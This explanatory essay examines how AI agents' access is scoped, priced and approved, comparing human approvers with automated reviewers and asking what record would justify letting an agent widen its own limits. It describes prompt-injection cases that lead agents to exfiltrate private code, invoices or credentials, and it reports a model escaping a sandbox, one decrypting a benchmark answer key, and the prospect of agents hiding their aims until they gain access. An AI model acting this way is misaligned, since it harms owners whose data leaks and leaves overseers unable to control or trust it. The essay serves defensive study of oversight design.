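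An economical agent first reads the code for six minutes, which costs 9 units. It then requests write access, and the surcharge brings the price to about 14 units per minute. After another six minutes, it has pushed the repair and given up both permissions, for a total of 93 units. An agent that asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would have paid 240 units and held write access more than three times as long.

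In the next task, the assistant summarises issues in another public repository, and one issue contains a planted instruction to collect the owner's private code and publish it. The assistant starts requesting read access to private repositories, one per minute. Since it now has both untrusted input and sensitive data, the multiplier is 3, and the surcharge grows with each request. By the eighth repository, the total price has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units per minute.

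The issuer accepts a request only if the budget could cover the resulting price for ten minutes, so it does not grant the ninth. Instead, the owner receives a single notice, which grows to cover 22 private repositories that the agent requests during a task that should only summarize issues. About ten minutes later, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. Before then, the ceiling blocks the agent from opening a pull request, which would let it publish the code. The ceiling also blocks a second attempt, even though the agent no longer has access to the private code.

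The budget limits how long an agent can hold extra access, whatever the model does. Starting with a full budget, the agent can use at most 600 + 60 × 5 = 900 units in an hour. That is enough to hold access to five private repositories for the whole hour at 3 units per minute each, or fewer with the surcharge.

However, an attacker does not need access for an hour. At the same prices, an agent that copied each repository in ten seconds and then gave up access could read all 48 of the owner's private repositories in about eight minutes and still have more than two-thirds of its budget. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a disclosure can happen in seconds, and recommend that the ceiling cover any access whose misuse cannot be undone, or that a person approve each use of it. The budget is more useful for discouraging an agent from keeping access it no longer needs and for drawing attention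 to a burst of unusual requests.

It also gives attackers a new way to block legitimate work, since an injected agent can use up the budget. All the protections assume that the agent can't bypass the issuer. If a tool keeps its own broad token, the issuer may deduct from the budget for reading one repository while the tool can reach fifty.

The scheme makes it easier than Progent does for an agent to give up access, because the agent can usually get it back without asking anyone. It also shows the agent the price of each option and the running cost of unused permissions. If the agent needs the same permission in many tasks, the system suggests adding it to the baseline, but the owner decides.

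Parkinson and colleagues propose this but have run no experiments with real agents. The figures in the example come from a short simulation with illustrative values. Nobody yet knows whether a model that tends to choose needlessly powerful tools would choose differently if it saw a price. It might ignore the prices, or it might save its budget by leaving the task unfinished. Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing agents with no prices, with an instruction to prefer narrow access, with visible prices only, and with visible prices and an enforced budget. Comparing the last two would show whether seeing prices is enough to change what agents do or whether the budget must also be enforced.

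## Who should judge an agent's request for wider access?

However well an owner designs an agent's limits, some requests for wider access still go to an approver, as in Progent and the scheme with budgets. Most of the evidence on how well people and models judge requests comes from coding agents, where most requests are to run one command and few are to change a whole scope.

### How often do people catch a dangerous command?

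Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode, its automated reviewer, the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

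The testers became less careful as they worked, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because even fresh testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.

The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. If Claude Code had required approval from both, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is only 6 more than the reviewer alone. Adding an approver as inattentive as these testers would have made almost no difference.

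There are good reasons not to read this as a general comparison of people and models. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the commands were planted and obviously dangerous. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so their own projects were not at risk. The experiment also compares the reviewer with people who mostly click through prompts. Anthropic's earlier engineering article says that auto mode would arguably be a step down for someone who carefully checks every action, and that it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

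Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how harmful each session was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant something at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

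This comparison avoids planted commands but has other weaknesses. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode's percentage would be lower even if it prevented no additional harm.

### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

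Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, users approved 97.1% of requests over one week, and 13.4% of sessions started with a setting that skips approval altogether (Giri and Raina, 2026, *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro*).

A high approval rate does not by itself show that people are careless. If 3% of requests are bad, a perfect approver will approve 97%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer rarely gets in the way. To judge an approver, one has to know how many of the approved requests were bad, which planted commands can reveal.

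Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running privileged commands and reading secrets. Of these users, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was similar, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote. A developer may therefore inspect every line an agent writes and still approve, without close review, a command that deletes data, because the deletion never appears in the code.

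Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and also see more prompts. The survey relies on self-reports from a non-random sample, so it cannot show that awareness causes carelessness, but it gives some reason to doubt that more warnings would help.

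In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Among the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Some interviewees approved familiar prompts without reading them when a deadline was close.

### Do people judge a whole plan better than single steps?

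Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission prompts, so they evidently read the plans. An owner might therefore get better decisions by asking a person once about access for a whole task than by asking at every step.

In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in while supervising an agent because it had misunderstood the task, and 51% because it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People know what they asked for, so they can compare a plan with it, but judging a command may require technical knowledge they lack or have no time to apply.

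However, users may reject a plan without detecting any danger in it. They may prefer another design, and plans may deserve rejection more often than commands do. Anthropic did not plant dangerous plans in its study to test whether users would notice them. A scope is also harder to picture than a plan, because it lists what the agent could do rather than what it intends to do. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules for the whole day blocked less overreach than those who judged each action.

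A person who approves an agent's steps one at a time can miss a violation, however carefully they check each request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Because of a planted instruction, the agent fills a file called report.csv with the individual invoice entries instead of the totals. It then requests permission to send the auditor this file. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and nothing in the request shows what the file contains.

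Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen would help. They divided 80 volunteers among four versions, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
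| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last version would tell the approver that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. It takes these facts from a record of the agent's actions, never from the agent's own account. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging that information reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the further reduction may be due to chance.

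Even with the plainest screen, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The comparison is rough because the tasks were different. The volunteers also saw only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and people probably judge requests better when they see few and have reason to expect trouble. An owner can create those conditions by having a model settle the routine requests and pass on only the doubtful ones, with the evidence.

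### What automated reviewers check and what they miss

Amazon introduced a reviewer for Kiro in November 2026. The user's own rules settle about 70% of actions, and a model reviews the rest. In a week of internal use, the model referred about 2% of the actions it reviewed to the user. The reviewers in Claude Code and Codex mostly decide on their own and involve a person only after repeated refusals or when the agent chooses to ask.

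| | Claude Code | Codex | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (March 2026) | GPT-5.4 (April 2026) | An Anthropic model |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox | Under 1% of reviewed actions |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases | – |
| Limit on repeated refusals | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews | 3 in a row |

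An automated reviewer can judge an agent's requests without widening the agent's standing scope. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox stays the same, and the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person. If it refuses, the user can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry goes through the reviewer again, which may still refuse. Anthropic also keeps some decisions away from its reviewer. For example, no mode in Claude Code automatically approves a tool that the user has explicitly marked "ask".

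The 17% miss rate for Claude Code comes from real cases in which Claude tried to do something dangerous in an Anthropic employee's session. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The user asked for a clean-up but did not consent to that method. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

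*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests that make the user's goal clear but leave open which resources the request covers, how much the agent may affect or how much risk is acceptable. Claude Code's automated review missed 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). One reason is that more than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the reviewing model. Among the actions that did reach it, the model missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

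Ji and colleagues say that their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Together, the figures suggest that the reviewer's miss rate depends greatly on how clearly the user expressed their wishes. It is low for obviously dangerous commands and high when the user's words could cover either a modest action or a drastic one. This matters because agents often request wider access when their instructions do not settle what they need.

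Ji and colleagues tested the version available in spring 2026, and Anthropic has changed the product since. The reviewer now sees whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether code is going to a public or private repository. It also has explicit rules for secrets and confidential data. The safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the system, waited for Anthropic to strengthen it, and then tried attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

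These attacks were malicious, so the improvement may not carry over to honest but ambiguous requests. Anthropic's August report gives no new result for AmPermBench.

The same report describes a prompt injection evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when those models ran without a reviewer, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the reviewer's effect. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a reviewer helps, since attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automated review.

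Simon Willison, a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection, responded to the report on his blog. He accepts that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. In the meantime, he would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

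### Should the approver read the agent's explanation?

An agent that asks for wider access can usually explain why it needs that access. Anthropic hides this explanation from its reviewer, which reads only the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposes. In Anthropic's example, an agent might justify a bad action by writing "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier." The reviewer also does not see the results of the agent's tools, which keeps most planted instructions from reaching it.

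Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results. The reviewer then did worse on the overeager actions, perhaps because the transcript was longer and the agent's framing influenced the decision. A reviewer given only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

A reviewer that sees no tool results cannot check whether the agent made up a detail. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the agent may have found that number by looking up the user's jobs, or it may have invented it. OpenAI's reviewer does see tool results, along with the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only lookups. Neither company has published a test of the two designs on the same requests.

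An agent's explanation is useful evidence for its request only if the agent would be less likely to give that explanation when the request is bad. Suppose one request in twenty is for access the task doesn't need. If the agent describes the access as necessary every time, the approver learns nothing from the description, and the chance that the access is unneeded remains 5%.

Suppose the agent points to specific evidence, such as the line in a build log that names the file it wants to read, and the approver looks it up. If 90% of the necessary requests pass this check and only 10% of the unneeded ones do, the chance that a request is unneeded falls to 0.6% when it passes and rises to 32% when it fails. All of this information comes from the check, while the agent's explanation helps the approver find the evidence. The explanation helps much less if an attacker could have written the log.

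People often skip this step. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 people which personal data a future assistant should be able to share with its tools. Some of the data the assistant requested wasn't needed for the task. Participants agreed to share this data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they judged it unnecessary. An agent that can convince people it needs something is therefore likely to get it. The SelfAudit experiment suggested that models may also convince themselves.

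Current models are very persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss political issues by text with either a model or a human persuader. The models changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared for the issues and could earn bonuses. The models' advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims they make, about 37 per conversation. A model restricted to messages of human length and speed made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters.

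Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were barely more likely to feel that it had lied. An approver who reads a long, confident explanation from an agent may likewise be unable to tell which parts are true.

This evidence is indirect. The conversations lasted about 14 minutes and concerned politics or charity, and the researchers had instructed the models to persuade. An approver usually spends seconds on a prompt and can check many of the facts in an access request. Still, the results are a reason to show approvers a short explanation with one or two claims they can verify, and not to let the agent argue with an approver who hesitates. An agent under a length limit would still be persuasive, since the restricted model matched some of the world's best debaters.

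Few researchers have tested this directly by having agents write access requests for people to judge. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes close, but it varied the evidence on the screen rather than the agent's argument. A more direct test would show approvers the same requests with no explanation, an honest explanation or a misleading one, and count how many bad requests they approve in each case.

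Many people would not always read an agent's explanation carefully. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% said they sometimes skimped on reading an agent's reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information.

### Can a model predict what the user would allow?

A model could try to predict the user's own answer to a request instead of judging whether the request is safe. Wu, Yang and colleagues built such a system from their study participants' decisions. For each new request, a language model received the person's earlier decisions, details such as their age group and attitude to privacy, and high-confidence recommendations based on people who had made similar choices.

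The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% on the quarter of requests about which it was most confident, but answering only those would leave the other three quarters to the user. Without any of the person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, and with decisions about one to four earlier tasks, it rose to 77.7%.

These figures are less impressive than they look. People had allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions, so a system that always allowed it would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the predictor with no history. The full system also granted access in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. The researchers left out decisions in which people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, keeping only "always share" and "never share" choices, which are probably easier to predict.

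Accuracy also varied from person to person, exceeding 90% for about a third of the participants but averaging only 69.7% for the hardest-to-predict fifth. People who share freely in some areas and refuse in others are harder to predict, because their choices about sharing travel plans may mislead the system about their willingness to share financial information.

A person's past approvals may be a poor guide to what they want. Almost every participant shared some data the task did not need. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline. A predictor trained on Claude Code users' answers could reach 97% accuracy by approving everything, including every request that a tired user should have refused. Better training data would be decisions people made with time to think, or their reactions after learning what the agent did with its access.

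Predicting what a user would approve is therefore more suitable for matters of taste than for security. Whether an assistant may tell a music service what someone listens to depends mainly on that person's preference. But a user's preferences don't determine whether a command will destroy a database, and a user who has approved a hundred harmless commands has expressed no opinion about a destructive one.

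### Is a reviewer from the same model family independent?

Claude Code and Codex each use a model from the agent's own developer as the reviewer. Such a reviewer can still be partly independent. Its job differs from the agent's, so it is under no pressure to finish the task. If the reviewer cannot see the text that misled the agent, it will not be misled the same way. But two models with similar training may misunderstand the same things.

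Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1% of its tasks, and a reviewer model missed 11% of harmful actions in a test. Multiplying the two gives harm in 0.11% of tasks, but only if the reviewer catches the agent's real mistakes as reliably as it caught harmful actions in the test. If both models wrongly assume that "clean up" permits deletion, the reviewer will tend to approve the deletions that the agent wrongly attempts.

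Anthropic's results are compatible with this worry. Its reviewer missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to send data outside the company but 17% of the real overeager actions. The two sets also differ in other ways, and the 17% is only about nine misses.

Choosing a reviewer from another developer may not solve the problem, since different models tended to make the same needless calls in *OVERACT*. Even people and models seem to overlook some of the same things, since Anthropic's testers blocked about 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed. A less able reviewer could also be worse overall, because Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models are better at recognising both risks and the user's intent.

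Shared training would matter most if an agent had aims of its own. Trębacz and colleagues say their reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model may write a request that looks harmless. A reviewer with the same hidden aims might approve even a request that looked suspicious. Anthropic's reviewer would have one advantage, since it judges actions without reading the agent's account of them, but it too is a Claude model.

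The owner of an agent can measure how independent a reviewer is from the agent's ordinary mistakes. To do this, the owner collects harmful actions that the agent actually attempted and gives them to several reviewers, including a model from the agent's family, a model from another family and a careful person. The best choice is the reviewer that catches the most of these actions without blocking too much legitimate work. A second reviewer is worth adding only if it catches many that the first misses. Anthropic's 52 cases are a start on such a collection, but they are too few to distinguish reviewers whose miss rates differ by only a few percentage points.

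## What would show that an agent can be trusted to widen its own limits?

A collection of past failures helps an owner choose a reviewer, but to let an agent widen its scope without any reviewer, the owner needs evidence about the agent itself. One could argue that self-set limits are pointless whatever the evidence, because a trustworthy agent will behave well without them and an untrustworthy one will not keep to them.

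Both premises are false as they stand, although part of the argument survives as an objection to widening.

### Why a trustworthy agent still needs limits

A trustworthy agent can still make mistakes, and people can still deceive it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt included routine set-up steps, but it also told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did this in 24 of 25 runs.

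The instruction came from the user, whose requests Claude is supposed to follow, so Claude's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A limit that blocked access to the credentials file, or stopped the agent from sending data to unknown addresses, would have prevented the theft however loyal the agent was.

Limits do not become less important as agents improve. Anthropic says a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access is now routine. Failures have become less likely, but the damage one failure could do keeps growing. For example, if the failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000 while the possible loss rises from 100 to 10,000, the expected loss per task rises from 0.1 to 1. More capable models are also better at finding ways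 around restrictions. Anthropic has seen Claude escape a sandbox to finish a task.

### How an agent can bind itself

An agent may set a limit at one time and want to break it at another, which the second premise doesn't account for. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. The economist Schelling opens *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command* with the passage where Ulysses gives this instruction.

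The philosopher Jon Elster made this story the standard example of self-binding. According to Verbeek (2007), Elster holds that people commit themselves when they act now to make their later options a proper subset of those they would otherwise have had. Progent's solver applies nearly the same test when it checks whether a new policy narrows the old one. An agent that drafts its scope before it reads any stranger's text therefore binds itself as Ulysses did, provided that an enforcer, and not just a resolution in the agent's own notes, stops it from taking back what it gave up.

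*Ulysses Revisited* (2009), a chapter of Elster's book on self-binding, lists several ways people do this: they remove options, make them more costly, delay them, or avoid learning that they exist. For an agent, an enforcer can remove a permission, a budget can make it costly, a waiting period can delay it, and a gate can hide the tool until the agent needs it.

Self-binding raises the question of which version of the agent to obey. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, says that in familiar cases people side with the earlier self. If someone asks a friend to keep their car keys and demands them back when drunk, the friend should refuse. But he notes that people normally want their later preferences to decide. For example, someone who books a ski holiday eight months ahead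 tries to predict what they will want when the holiday comes. Schelling adds that he can't impartially judge people who refuse to get out of bed, because he writes only when he is awake.

As an agent works, it may read planted instructions, or it may read a log file that shows where the fault is. Either can make it want more access, and it may be unable to tell which one it is responding to. Its earlier scope was set before it had read any planted instructions, so it makes sense to keep that scope in force until someone who has not read the text can judge the request. Elster (2000) notes in *Ulysses Unbound* that Ulysses also put wax in his rowers' ears, which kept them from hearing the Sirens. Anthropic protects its reviewing model in a similar way by hiding the results of the agent's tools.

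Elster also quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions. The remark applies to agents too, since an agent that narrows its scope usually does so because its owner or developer told it to. The owner or developer is then binding the agent, and using the agent's knowledge of the task to decide where the limits should go.

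A limit that nobody can lift has drawbacks. The first version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the user's own. No component outside the virtual machine could grant the agent an exception, so neither a persuasive instruction nor a tired user could get those limits lifted. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside and kept only code execution inside, so that Claude could help the user fix a failed start.

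Self-binding cannot correct an agent that already misunderstands the task or has its own aims when it drafts its scope. It also stops working if the agent can widen its scope at will, because a hijacked agent could then undo its earlier limits. An owner can let an agent narrow its scope without first establishing that it is trustworthy, but to let it widen its scope without approval, the owner needs either good evidence about the agent or outer limits that would keep any failure tolerable.

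### How long a clean record would have to be

The most obvious evidence is a record of cases in which the agent widened its limits and nothing went wrong. If each widening has the same independent probability p of causing a failure, the probability of n clean cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n clean cases would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

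*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 clean operations can be reasonably sure only that the complication rate is below about 3%.

Suppose that each widening brings a benefit of 1, perhaps by saving someone a few minutes, and that a failure causes a loss of L. Widening is worthwhile on average if pL is less than 1. If the owner uses the upper bound of 3/n for p, n must be greater than 3L. A single failure in the record raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so n must then be greater than about 4.7L. The last column assumes that the agent widens its scope ten times per working day.

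| Loss from a failure (L) | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed with one failure | Time needed with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 47 | 3 working days |
| 100 | 300 | 470 | 30 working days |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | About 12 years |

If a unit of benefit is three minutes of a maintainer's time, a loss of 100 is five hours of work and a loss of 10,000 is 500 hours. An owner can therefore establish within weeks that an agent is reliable enough to risk a lost afternoon, but no agent will stay in use long enough to show that it is reliable enough to risk the loss of a company's main database. Self-driving cars have the same problem. In the United States, human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a type of car would have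 to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

The upper bound is a cautious choice, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that such caution can backfire in decisions. It recommends using all prior knowledge and the whole range of uncertainty about the failure rate. If the owner starts by assuming that every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the expected rate after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2), and 98 cases are enough for a loss of 100. Another common starting assumption puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1. The expected rate is then 0.5/(n + 1), and 49 cases are enough. The number of clean cases needed can therefore vary about sixfold with assumptions that the record does not settle, but it always grows in proportion to the loss.

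### Why a clean record may mislead

The calculation treats the cases as independent, but an agent's cases often are not, because the same maintainer may give it the same kind of job in the same repository every day. If 300 cases cover only ten kinds of task, and the agent always behaves the same way within each kind, the owner effectively has ten cases, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that when an assessor doubts that test results are independent, a perfect record can justify less confidence than a record with a few failures. One explanation is that a perfect record could be a long streak of luck in easy conditions, whereas isolated failures among many successes suggest that failures do not come in runs. Salako and Zhao also find that if an assessor has too little confidence in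 a system before testing it, a long run of favourable results eventually lowers that confidence.

The assumption that cases are independent is even less realistic when attackers choose them and can try repeatedly. Anthropic reports that single attempts at prompt injection succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on one benchmark. When attackers can adapt their method over 100 attempts, they succeed 5% to 6% of the time. A record from months without attacks can't be used to estimate either rate.

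Widening an agent's limits also puts it in new situations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, ask how much a record from one setting is worth in another. In their example, a self-driving car has driven safely through the winter and now has to drive in summer. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, then on their other assumptions 1,000 clean winter cases are worth about as much as 120 clean summer ones. With 200 clean summer cases, the first 1,000 winter cases raise confidence in the car only from 84.4% to about 89.9%, and further winter cases hardly help.

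Even this modest transfer depends on a good reason to think the new setting is no worse. An owner may have such a reason when an agent moves from one repository to a similar one. But deleting repositories is plainly more dangerous than reading them, and a thousand clean reads are almost no evidence of how the agent will handle deletion.

The agent itself may change too. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), a senior manager on Anthropic's security team, describes an agent that helps the team respond to incidents. In November 2025, the team replaced the agent's underlying model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and left its tools, permissions and instructions unchanged. During a later incident, the agent noticed that it had already found the cause and that no human had arrived. For the first time, it asked another agent, which had access to the code, to write a fix.

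The result was harmless, because a person reviewed the repair before it took effect. But the agent's authority had grown without any change in its permissions, and nobody could have predicted how from the old model's record. Bishop and colleagues say that safe operation before an upgrade can count as evidence afterwards if someone shows convincingly that the upgrade did not make the system less safe. Higher scores on ability tests would not show this, since here the improvement in ability caused the new behaviour. An owner who cannot show it should start counting safe operation again from zero, at least for actions with a large possible loss.

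A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reports that one Claude model identified the benchmark it was running on and decrypted the answer key. That model used the recognition to find answers, but a model could also use it to behave well only during tests.

The last difficulty is with agents that have aims of their own. Even a small chance that a system is very unsafe can account for most of the total risk, as Strigini (2025) illustrates with new aircraft. If 90% of new models have an accident at most once in 10 million flights, but 10% have one every 100 flights, the risk of flying in a new model is about 1 in 1,000. A run of safe flights then lowers the estimated risk, because an unsafe model would probably have crashed by then.

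A clean record is evidence that an agent isn't careless. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent causes a failure, on average, once in every 100 times it widens its limits, and a 90% chance that it never does. After 300 widenings without a failure, the chance that the agent is careless falls to about 0.5%. But suppose the 10% is instead the chance that the agent will behave perfectly until it has enough access to pursue its own aims. Until then, its record would be the same as a good agent's, so the chance stays at 10% however long the record is. If such an agent would cause a loss of 10,000 once it had wider access, the expected loss from granting that access is still 1,000.

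### What an owner can do instead of waiting

An owner can decide in stages how far to trust an agent. Bishop and colleagues study a method in which some safe operation justifies a limited amount more, which then provides further evidence. The method starts with the assessor's confidence, before any operation, that the system will never fail. It then makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that confidence.

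For example, suppose a system has had 100 clean cases. To be 95% confident that the next 20 will also be clean, an assessor must have been at least 50% confident beforehand that the system never fails. That requirement rises to 82% for the next 100 cases and to 95% for the next 10,000, at which point the clean record has added almost nothing. An assessor can therefore justify a small extension mainly from experience, but a large one depends mostly on what people already believed.

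Bishop and colleagues think it is plausible to be substantially confident that a simple safety monitor in a closed site, such as a mine, will operate perfectly. They don't think this is plausible for complex software that relies on machine learning. The owner of a language model would need a weaker version of the method, which assumes only that failures are probably very rare and is useful for shorter periods. Both versions assume that the system and its use stay the same.

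A company should measure such trials in cases, not months. If a clean record justifies five times as much further operation, two clean months justify ten more when the number of agents is fixed. But if the company has been adding agents at a steady rate since the start and keeps doing so, the agents will handle all the cases that the record justifies in about three months.

Some evidence about an agent's safety is available before it fails. Researchers on self-driving cars distinguish accidents from "leading indicators", such as near misses, which may show how safe a vehicle will be. An agent's owner could similarly count how often the agent widened its limits when the task did not require it, even if no harm resulted. If an agent does this one time in twenty, a hundred cases will almost certainly include at least one instance. It is uncertain how closely needless widening predicts serious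 failures, but an agent that does it often is a poor candidate for wider limits.

The owner can also reduce L instead of increasing n. If a backup reduces the loss from a bad edit from 100 to 10, the owner needs 30 clean cases instead of 300. This is the main reason to start with actions that people can reverse. Reducing L also helps with every weakness in the record, because the owner can still tolerate a small loss if the cases were not independent, the model is new, or the agent has been hiding its aims.

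Schelling observes that people already apply this criterion to one another. We expect people to stop a drunk friend who tries to give away all their money or do anything else "momentous and irreversible", even if they would let the friend do something less seriously foolish. Clinton similarly recommends that humans review "one-way" decisions by agents that read untrusted material. For instance, an agent that uses web searches to write emails might create drafts but never send them.

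Reserving irreversible actions for a person might cause few interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by its customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, a Claude model judged reversibility from limited context, and nearly half the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually undo a change. The share could be much higher for an agent that handles payments or correspondence.

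The type of tool alone doesn't determine whether an action is reversible. The owner can restore a deleted branch if a copy exists, but can't undo the disclosure of a password to a stranger. Reading data changes nothing, yet it can be the first step in such a disclosure. The owner should therefore ask whether people could undo everything the agent might do with the wider scope, and whether they would notice in time.

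Finally, evidence can come from sources other than the agent's conduct. Bishop and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator asks for safety arguments with two "legs". The first is evidence that the makers built the system well, and the second is independent checking, including statistical tests. For an agent, the first could include how its developer trained it and what researchers find when they examine its internal workings. Such examinations cannot yet rule out hidden aims, but unlike a clean record, they could in principle distinguish an agent with hidden aims from one without them.

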